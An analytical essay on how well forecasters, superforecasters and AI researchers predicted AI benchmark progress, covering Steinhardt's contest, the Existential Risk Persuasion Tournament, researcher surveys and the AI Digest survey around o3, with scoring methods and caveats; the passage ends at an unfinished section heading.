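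His account of what he had left out was better supported. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text as well, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. His biggest idea, a better way to choose among solutions, worked in the paper that set the record, but it added nothing to the official answer.

Steinhardt had noticed that Chinchilla held the overall record on MMLU, but Minerva did much better on scientific and technical subjects, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model that combined the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and reach 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, so its crowd expected less from a year of research than from combining two existing models. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would do the equivalent of combining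 them. He then allowed for further progress, mostly from general improvements to language models.

That was right, since GPT-4 reached 86.4% without special prompting or the ability to look things up. He had slightly underestimated how much a bigger model would help. He had also expected researchers to use better prompts. These were publicly available and would probably have raised the score further, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU result with them by the deadline.

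### Knowing the score in advance

The participant who skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score had entered both Hypermind's contest and a large tournament on existential risk. They also skipped some other questions. Their account suggests that they knew the score while Hypermind's question was open. If so, one member of a crowd whose median forecast was 72.5% knew that a model had already reached 86.4%.

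When a question asks about the state of the art, an unpublished score can set a minimum for the answer. Suppose someone held Steinhardt's forecast and then learned privately that GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. If they were sure that OpenAI would announce the score by June, they could rule out everything lower. About 34% of Steinhardt's probability lay above 86.4%, so scaling it up to 100% would make the curve about 2.9 times higher there and add ln 2.9, or 1.1, to the log score. A bolder insider might decide that nobody else was likely to do better in time and put half of the probability within half a point of 86.4%. Steinhardt's curve gave about 3.6% to each percentage point in that region, so this insider would gain ln(0.50/0.036), or 2.6.

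That is a large advantage for someone who has shown no skill at forecasting. The insider would gain it again on every copy of the question and, to a smaller extent, on any other benchmark where GPT-4 set a record. On a leaderboard, one piece of private information could look like consistently good judgement. The advantage is not quite certain, because the insider still has to guess when the company will publish. It would have been much smaller on MATH, where the record depended on what another team did with the model.

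Some people at OpenAI had useful information before GPT-4 was finished. The company predicted the model's results on most of a programming benchmark from smaller models that had used at most a thousandth as much computing power, and it recorded the predictions before training ended. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

Other readers disagreed about whether the participant had needed to abstain. One argued that a prediction market should encourage insiders to take part, because their knowledge makes the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that employees and outside testers owe it to the company to keep its secrets, so an insider who takes part wrongs the company, whatever the effect on the market. Both points are reasonable, but they leave out that inside knowledge makes an insider's own score a worse guide to their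 ability.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Benchmark questions cover only part of what GPT-4 and its predecessor changed. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on an earlier model. By then, researchers had already answered two surveys about when AI would reach a long list of milestones.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, of 352 researchers in 2016. They expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and surgery by 2053. A second survey, in the summer of 2022, repeated the questions on 32 milestones almost word for word and closed about three months before ChatGPT was released. The third, in October 2023, came after the release of GPT-4 and had 2,778 respondents.

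The last two surveys allow a rough before-and-after comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the predicted date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11. The average change was 1.0 year earlier. Since a year had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait had shortened by about two years. Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the typical predicted date had moved about three years later.

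The longer-range forecasts moved much further. In 2022 the respondents together gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year later they put the date at 2047, after moving it by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 may not directly account for all of the earlier dates. In a test that covered about half the respondents, the answers had changed by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 milestones, all towards earlier dates. Some of these involve language, such as writing a bestselling novel and answering open-ended questions, but another is outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Researchers may have seen progress in robotics that year, or the chatbots may have made them more optimistic about AI in general. If general optimism was the cause, the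 21 earlier dates largely reflect a single change in outlook.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2023, respondents who had to name a year for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. Those who had to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift since 2022. The shift was probably still real, because even the longer estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. But opinions on this question can change a lot without a dramatic release. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date for a similar milestone moved from 2062 to 2076.

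### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

By early 2023, enough time had passed to check some of the 2016 predictions. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and that the researchers had expected about 9. He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability p<sub>i</sub> given to each milestone and the outcome o<sub>i</sub>, where o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it didn't:

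$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance adds 0.81 to the sum if AI reaches it and 0.01 if it doesn't. Giving every milestone a 50% chance produces a score of 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore also rescored their forecasts as if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, which gave about 0.27, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, which gave 0.29. He concluded that their overall sense of the pace had been fairly good.

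The researchers showed much less skill at predicting which milestones would be met. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave each milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore scored the researchers slightly harshly, because he usually rounded their probabilities down. Even so, the survey's predictions for individual milestones appear to have been barely more useful than a good guess at the total.

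ChatGPT also had a large effect on the score. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that judges credited it with five new milestones, all of which Levermore also counted as met. If ChatGPT had come out a few months later and no other system had reached these five first, the researchers' Brier score would have improved to 0.14, using Levermore's table and rounding rule. But AI would have reached only five milestones when they had expected nine, so they would have looked too optimistic about the pace. With ChatGPT's milestones included, their expected total looked almost exactly right.

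### How many milestones did ChatGPT meet?

The first five rows below match the predicted waits Alexander gives, though he does not list the five milestones together. The years are the researchers' median predictions. Alexander and Levermore disagreed on the milestone in the sixth row.

| Milestone | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | Alexander's date | Levermore's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
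| Learn to sort lists longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | Met |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions in the same way | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Met |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | Met |
| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Met |
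| Write a history essay that would get a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | Not met |

The 2022 respondents' predictions were far too late on all six. They expected the first five to take about four to ten years, but each took a few months. The exact timing of ChatGPT doesn't explain these errors, because all five predictions would still have been too late if OpenAI had waited another year.

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed view and gave whatever number of years sounded right for a problem that seemed hard but not impossible. Answers in the 2022 survey about milestones that AI had already reached support him. A poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, for example, but researchers predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Some may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do.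 The ChatGPT milestones hadn't already been reached, yet the answers about them were no better. If Alexander is right, most of the misses had one cause, a habit of giving round numbers, and ChatGPT exposed it on several questions at once.

It is hard to say how many questions that was. The surveys asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe feasibility directly. Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly shown, and warned that they might have done more in private. His 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15.

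The wording of each milestone also makes it harder to decide whether a system has met it. A system that explains a game must give an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so an explanation could qualify without being true. The sorting milestone requires a system to learn the method without being given the form of the solution. A chatbot has probably read hundreds of descriptions of sorting methods, so a strict judge could say that it was given the solution. A milestone on writing simple Python programs is similarly unclear. The system is supposed to receive only a specification and some examples, but that limit could apply to the user's request or to everything the system saw in training.

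The ruling on the history essay makes a noticeable difference to the researchers' score. In February 2023 Levermore judged that the milestone had not been met, while Alexander judged that it was met that year. GPT-4 was announced a few weeks after Levermore's cut-off, and its exam results support Alexander's date. In OpenAI's simulated exams it earned the top mark of 5 in Advanced Placement US History, a college-level course for American high-school students, and a 4 in World History. But those exams also include multiple-choice questions, and the milestone requires the essay to pass a plagiarism detector. If Levermore had ruled the other way, the researchers' Brier score would have gone from 0.21 to 0.24, almost as bad as giving every milestone a 50% chance.

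Alexander praises the 2016 respondents for predicting the exact year of the essay milestone, 2023, but the published summary of the same survey gives 2026. He used the median answer, and the two dates apparently reflect different ways of combining the responses.

GPT-4 clearly left other milestones unmet. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an easier contest for high-school students. It is less clear whether GPT-4 met the translation milestone, which was to translate as well as an amateur who speaks both languages. OpenAI translated MMLU into 26 languages and found that GPT-4 beat the previous best English score in 24 of them. That shows good comprehension, but the test didn't measure how well GPT-4 translates.

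Milestones like these are harder to count than benchmark questions, whose number is known even if the correlation between them isn't. A strict judge might say that ChatGPT and GPT-4 settled two or three milestones, and a generous one might say six or seven. Clearer evidence since then hasn't removed the difficulty. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI-proved theorems, the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but the forecaster looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

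## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt had to judge AI researchers by what they said in informal conversation, because none of them had recorded forecasts before Minerva. The tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, allowed a better comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute recruited both superforecasters and domain experts and asked them the same questions. Some of the questions covered MATH and MMLU, just as Minerva and then GPT-4 were about to change the records on both.

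### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. The superforecasters had earned that title in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting programme. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general.

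The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and revised their forecasts again. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

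The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. For questions that would take decades to resolve, they rewarded the people who best predicted other participants' answers. Even so, few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Participants debated 59 questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 in its accuracy analysis, 38 of which it could score by mid-2025. The larger figure probably treats each date as a separate question, since participants forecast the MATH record for both 2024 and 2030, for example. Because records never fall, two dates on one benchmark provide less information than two benchmarks.

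Few people answered any one question about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions. Hadshar reports that nine AI experts and about 33 superforecasters answered a question about when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human. Hadshar also reports that only five AI experts answered a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed. If the benchmark questions had similar numbers, the expert forecasts on AI come from a handful of people.

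Those people may not have been typical of their field either. One commenter on the institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about advanced AI. The 42% figure includes experts of all kinds, but it suggests that the organisers recruited many people who already followed AI closely.

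### The probabilities given to what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which has multiple-choice questions about long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

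| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The institute's averages are simple means of the four figures, with no adjustment for related questions, so a model that raised the scores on two benchmarks counts twice.

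The individual figures also depend on some choices not explained in the institute's summary. Participants mostly gave a few percentiles, such as a median and a 95th percentile, so the analyst has to draw a curve between those points to get a probability for the actual result. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 70% and a 95th percentile of 90%, and the record turns out to be 85%. A straight line between the points gives a 16% chance of a score at least that high, while a bell curve through them gives 11%. The analyst must also choose how to combine the forecasts, and a mean and a median can differ a lot when there are only a few forecasters. The difference between 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU is too small to interpret.

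The benchmark figures are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, none of the three benchmark results was clearly above either group's 95th percentile. The superforecasters came close to missing on MATH and MMLU, but they did much better than the Hypermind crowd had done on MATH in 2022. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY means that their central forecast was only slightly too low. The Olympiad result is the only one of the four that either group gave less than a 5% chance.

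Another forecast about QuALITY erred in the opposite direction. Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), asked Metaculus users in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* to forecast the best result on the harder part of QuALITY by January 2025. The crowd forecast 80.6, and the result was 69.7. This question had only 36 forecasters and a different scoring method, so it is weak evidence about the tournament's own question. But it shows that people could be too optimistic about a language benchmark in these years, perhaps because a record also depends on somebody running the test and publishing the score.

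### How much GPT-4 contributed

Large language models set all three benchmark records, and on two of the benchmarks GPT-4 had already produced much of the gain by 2023. When the tournament began, Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%. GPT-4 raised it to 86.4%, which covered about 19 of the 32.5 points left before a perfect score and set the minimum for the 2024 record.

The actual record on MATH can be estimated from the forecast probabilities. Steinhardt reported that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If they gave a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual record, that record would be about 87% if we interpolate between those two points with a bell curve, or nearly 90% with a straight line. By May 2023, GPT-4 with extra mathematical training had raised the record from 50.3% to 69.6%, about half of the eventual gain. If running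 code is allowed, GPT-4 had made about nine-tenths of the gain by that August, with a score of 84.3%.

It probably also affected a question about the price of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to have cost about $60 million already, though such estimates are very uncertain. Someone who expected laboratories to spend more on larger models would have given higher forecasts for both the cost and the benchmarks.

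The Olympiad medal came later, from newer systems, so a forecaster could have been right about the benchmarks and wrong about the medal. The medal still isn't fully independent of the benchmarks, because steady progress in mathematical reasoning would make both more likely. With an average correlation of 0.5 between the four results, the formula for the effective number of questions gives 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, and with a correlation of 0.2 it gives 2.5.

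The experts' lead on all four may come from a single disagreement. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts generally expected systems to reach capability milestones somewhat sooner than the other participants did. Anyone who held that view in 2022 would have given higher probabilities to all four outcomes. If progress had stalled, the same disagreement would have put the superforecasters ahead on all four.

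In one respect these errors are more informative than the Hypermind crowd's first miss on MATH, which depended on Minerva appearing on the last possible day. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, at least nine months before any deadline in 2024. A six-month delay would have changed none of the tournament's results, so bad luck with a release date doesn't explain the errors. The superforecasters who gave low probabilities misjudged how fast the field would move over two years.

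### Minerva and the first round

The tournament began in June 2022, and Google published Minerva on June 30. Participants submitted their first forecasts at different times, with a median date around July. Some therefore submitted them when the published MATH record was 6.9%, and others after Minerva had raised it to 50.3%.

The superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for the 2024 record was 55%. This was less than five points above a score Google had just announced, although there were two years left for progress. GPT-4 with extra mathematical training passed 55% in May 2023. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts from the start.

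Steinhardt took the 55% as evidence of poor intuitions, though he allowed that some superforecasters may have run out of time and that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. For someone who hadn't heard about Minerva, 55% doesn't look foolish. The previous year, the Hypermind crowd's central forecast for June 2024 was only 31%. A superforecaster who started from the old record of 6.9% and saw a small chance of reaching 55% within two years was expecting rapid progress by the standards of the time.

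The later forecasts are a better test of judgement, because by October everyone had had months to hear the news. One participant cited Steinhardt's report on the first year of his contest and took it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters as a group revised upwards. With a 95th percentile of 55%, they could hardly have given a 9.3% chance to a record that was certainly above 69%, so they almost certainly made the 9.3% forecast after learning about Minerva. The AI experts still thought the outcome more than twice as likely.

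MMLU provides another check, since Minerva never held the overall record there. Chinchilla's score was public before the tournament opened, so both groups could have known it from the first day. The experts gave the MMLU outcome 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, compared with 2.3 times on MATH. If the experts' advantage had come only from hearing about Minerva early, it should have been smaller on MMLU than on MATH. With so few experts, the difference between these ratios could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that Minerva explains the whole gap.

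McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment with AI in the past. He could easily see why people who got their information from headlines would think this, since AI had attracted exaggerated claims for about 75 years. He couldn't get the superforecasters to look closely enough at the new systems to see why he disagreed. When a subject has a long record of disappointments, generalist forecasters normally start from it, and this often works well, but in this case it led people to discount evidence they had already seen.

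Private information may also have helped some of the experts. One participant skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score early, but others with similar knowledge may have answered. Suppose eight experts gave the eventual outcome a 20% chance and a ninth, who knew about GPT-4, gave it 65%. The median would be 20%, but the mean would be 25%, which matches the institute's figure for the experts on MMLU. There is no evidence that this happened, but in a group this small, one well-informed person can make the experts as a whole look better informed than they were.

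### Steinhardt's ranking in 2023

In August 2023, Steinhardt compared all the forecasts for his contest's second year and ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind's crowd. The tournament had no questions for 2023, so he could not compare its forecasts with results. He instead compared them with Metaculus's latest forecasts for 2024, reasoning that a crowd with an extra year of information should be more accurate.

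He then looked at how likely Metaculus thought it was that each record would exceed each group's 95th percentile.

| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

If a group's 95th percentiles are well calibrated, a better-informed forecaster a year later should still give, on average, a 5% chance to results above them, though news in between will push some figures higher and others lower. The Metaculus crowd's four figures were all well above 5%, and the two for the superforecasters were the highest. But the crowd had by then seen GPT-4's results on both benchmarks. Because that one model raised all four figures, they are closer to one piece of evidence against each group than to two.

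The comparison also tended to favour optimists. A benchmark record can prove a low forecast wrong long before the deadline, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until then. An early check is therefore likely to make the pessimists look worse than the final results will.

Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2024 was nearly the same as the AI experts', with a median of 80.7% against their 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a record above that. He thought his was higher because he had practised calibration more, since beginners tend to make their ranges too narrow. The experts did have a narrower range than the superforecasters, but they looked better because their range was centred on higher scores.

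The order of the two groups stayed the same once the results were in, but the superforecasters' MMLU forecast did less badly than Metaculus had expected. Metaculus had given the record a roughly even chance of ending up above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 7.2%, which suggests that the record ended up just below that percentile.

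*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) overstates this ranking. It cites Steinhardt for the claim that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But nobody had measured the researchers' calibration in the first year. When Steinhardt described results as far out in the tail, he was referring to the Hypermind crowd's forecasts. He did find that experts who made formal forecasts in 2022 looked better than the superforecasters, but that doesn't show that any group of researchers improved.

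### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The experts' advantage disappears over the full set of resolved questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is about the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

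The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and adjusting for related questions would probably make it even less significant. But the same adjustment would also weaken the case that the groups were equally good, because a real difference in skill could easily go undetected with few independent questions.

Climate technology is one area where the superforecasters did better. Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so.

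| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts' hydrogen forecast was off by $4, compared with $3 for the superforecasters. The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as companies achieved, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did, possibly because specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies they study. The superforecasters' caution made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate, so the AI questions alone can't show whether the experts understood AI better or just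 expected more from technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two very simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and others concerned quantities that move slowly. Neither algorithm would have helped much on MATH. After Minerva, assuming no change gave a forecast of 50.3% for 2024, while continuing the record's recent rate of improvement in a straight line gave a perfect score before the end of 2023. A sensible forecast from the trend still required someone to judge how quickly it would flatten.

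Combining forecasts helped a good deal. The median forecast of the participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat the trend algorithm. Averaging works when some people are too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of the error in their mean forecast is

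$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If thirty forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error is 0.32σ², about the same as for three independent forecasters. Adding hundreds more people would hardly reduce it. Most people's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, so a larger crowd of the same kind would have been too low as well.

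Discussion may have made the superforecasters' errors more alike. Hadshar reports that the spread of their forecasts for the date of the first system to pass the four tests shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Convergence is useful if it brings forecasts closer to the truth, but if people are only moving toward each other's views, a group of thirty ends with fewer independent opinions than it started with.

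### Short-run accuracy and long-term risk

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well have distinctive views about the distant future. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the more accurate forecasters had clustered on one side of this disagreement, that would have been a reason to trust that side more.

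The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The experts' better forecasts on four AI questions therefore aren't a general reason to trust their higher estimates of risk.

A weak link could still exist without showing up in this data. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which weakens the correlation between scores and anything else. If only 16% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the observed correlation would be the true one multiplied by √0.16, or 0.4. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.12. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.12 would not be statistically significant.

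The long-range answers were not always consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Their median for the same event by 2100 was 3%, even though a later deadline cannot make the event less likely. Some of them must have answered carelessly, or at least without comparing the two questions. About 38% agreed that artificial general intelligence would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

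The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by then, and AI experts gave 9%. Other 2030 questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. A single advance in AI could affect all of these outcomes, as well as the 2030 records on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

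## OpenAI's o3 and a survey that was open when it was announced

Nobody recorded which participants in the 2022 tournament had heard about Minerva when they made their first forecasts. A later survey allows a cleaner comparison. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that beat several records by wide margins. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compares the people who answered before the announcement with those who answered after it.

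### What OpenAI announced

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems | 2% (best of any model) | About 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving 500 issues reported in real Python software | 55% (best when the survey opened) | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for strong high-school students | 83.3% (OpenAI's o1) | 96.7% |
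| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 78.0% (OpenAI's o1) | 87.7% |

Like o1, which OpenAI had introduced that September, o3 is a reasoning model. An ordinary language model can write out its working if prompted, as Minerva did, but its training to predict the next word doesn't reward working that leads to a right answer. To make a reasoning model, developers take a trained language model and give it many problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes long attempts, and the developers reward those that reach the right answer. Over many rounds, this form of reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use methods that succeed, such as checking an earlier step or trying a second approach.

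Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar process for a later model. The company first trained the model on reasoning written by other reasoning models, then used reinforcement learning with a length penalty to make it reason efficiently.

Reasoning models also tend to score higher when they can use more computing power on each question, either to reason for longer or to make more attempts. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, had scored 5%.

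The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A forecaster who didn't anticipate the method would probably have underestimated scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified for the same reason.

### Forecasts before and after the announcement

The respondents were inclined to expect rapid progress. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X, its newsletter and its staff's networks. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

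Even so, the early respondents hadn't expected a result like o3's on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, the score AI Digest adopted for o3, so OpenAI had passed the forecast a year early. AI Digest's rules limited a system to the cost of paying a human for the same work, and 24% was its estimate of what o3 would score within that limit.

Epoch AI puts the early median about 30% below the final result of 40.7%, and the later median about 10% above it. The 30% must mean percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would be about 28%, a score o3 had not reached. The early median was therefore around 11%. The later median was around 51% if the 10% also means percentage points, or 45% if it is relative.

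The median of all the respondents was 40%, less than a point from the result, but that accuracy depended on how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. The median doesn't describe what either group expected. A survey that closed on 19 December would have been about 30 points too low, and one that opened on 21 December would have been five or ten points too high. According to AI Futures Project, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. If nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%, only about a quarter of the later ones had to be below it for the combined median to fall there.

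Later respondents were also more optimistic about RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, although OpenAI had announced no o3 score on it. They seem to have taken the announcement as evidence about AI progress in general. For SWE-bench Verified, they could start from a new score almost 17 points above the old one. For Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and OSWorld (several hundred everyday computer tasks), they had to guess how much the improvement in reasoning would raise scores.

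The prediction site Manifold had a copy of the FrontierMath question whose highest answer covered any score from 30% to 100%. Traders came to give that answer an 89% probability. The organisers opened a second market with finer divisions to replace it because AI had "already exceeded expectations".

Answering early was a disadvantage on the leaderboard, but early forecasters could still rank near the top. The ranks that AI Futures Project gives for its own staff imply that early forecasters took 2 of the top 16 places and 8 of the top 41. They made up a third of the field, so they would have taken about 5 and 14 if timing had made no difference. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, still came third with forecasts from 13 December. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. An early forecaster who expected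 fast progress on the other benchmarks could do very well without anticipating o3.

### Why the comparison is only suggestive

AI Digest compared people who answered before the announcement with different people who answered after it, and did not assign them to the two groups at random. The groups may have differed anyway. For example, some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, and their followers may have joined at a particular time. News about o3 may also have attracted people who were excited by it, and they would have given higher forecasts than the early group even if nobody had changed their mind.

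The survey showed respondents the current record on each benchmark, but AI Digest updated those figures several weeks after the survey opened. Some people reasoned from the old record of 55% when forecasting SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI suspects the late update was the cause. The later group may therefore have included people who had heard about o3 but saw the old figures, and others who knew only the figures in the survey. This probably made the difference between the groups smaller than the full effect of the news.

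Even without o3, the SWE-bench Verified record that AI Digest accepted rose from 55% to 62% during December, so other news could also have changed forecasts. To isolate the effect of the announcement, AI Digest would have had to survey the same people again or show randomly chosen respondents different reference scores. On FrontierMath, a difference of 30 or 40 points is probably too large to be explained by who was recruited, especially as o3 had just raised the record twelvefold. Smaller differences on the other benchmarks would be much harder to interpret.

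### The results at the end of 2025

| Benchmark | Record shown when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | System behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Simular's agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
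| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-5.2 |

On RE-Bench, the code the system starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The figures for the other benchmarks are the share of tasks solved.

The median forecasts were much closer than most forecasts for MATH and MMLU in earlier contests, and they erred in both directions. Forecasters were seven points too high on SWE-benchVerified. Several had reasonably argued that progress is usually fast once scores begin to climb, and that laboratories work hard on this benchmark in particular. By the end of 2025, models had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many. In June 2026 gentic.news listed a score of 88.6% for a later Claude model, so a model reached the forecast level roughly half a year late.

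The Cybench forecast was the furthest off, at 20 points too low. Some respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5. It ran 39 of the test's 40 tasks, and the model solved 32.

o3 set none of these final records, but two related systems settled other questions in the survey. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Deep Research, a tool that OpenAI built on o3, reached the medium level for cybersecurity, and a smaller model called o3-mini reached it for acting autonomously. Both happened before OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. The median respondent had given the first outcome a 60% chance and the second 65%, so neither surprised respondents as a group.

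### One release or a common trend

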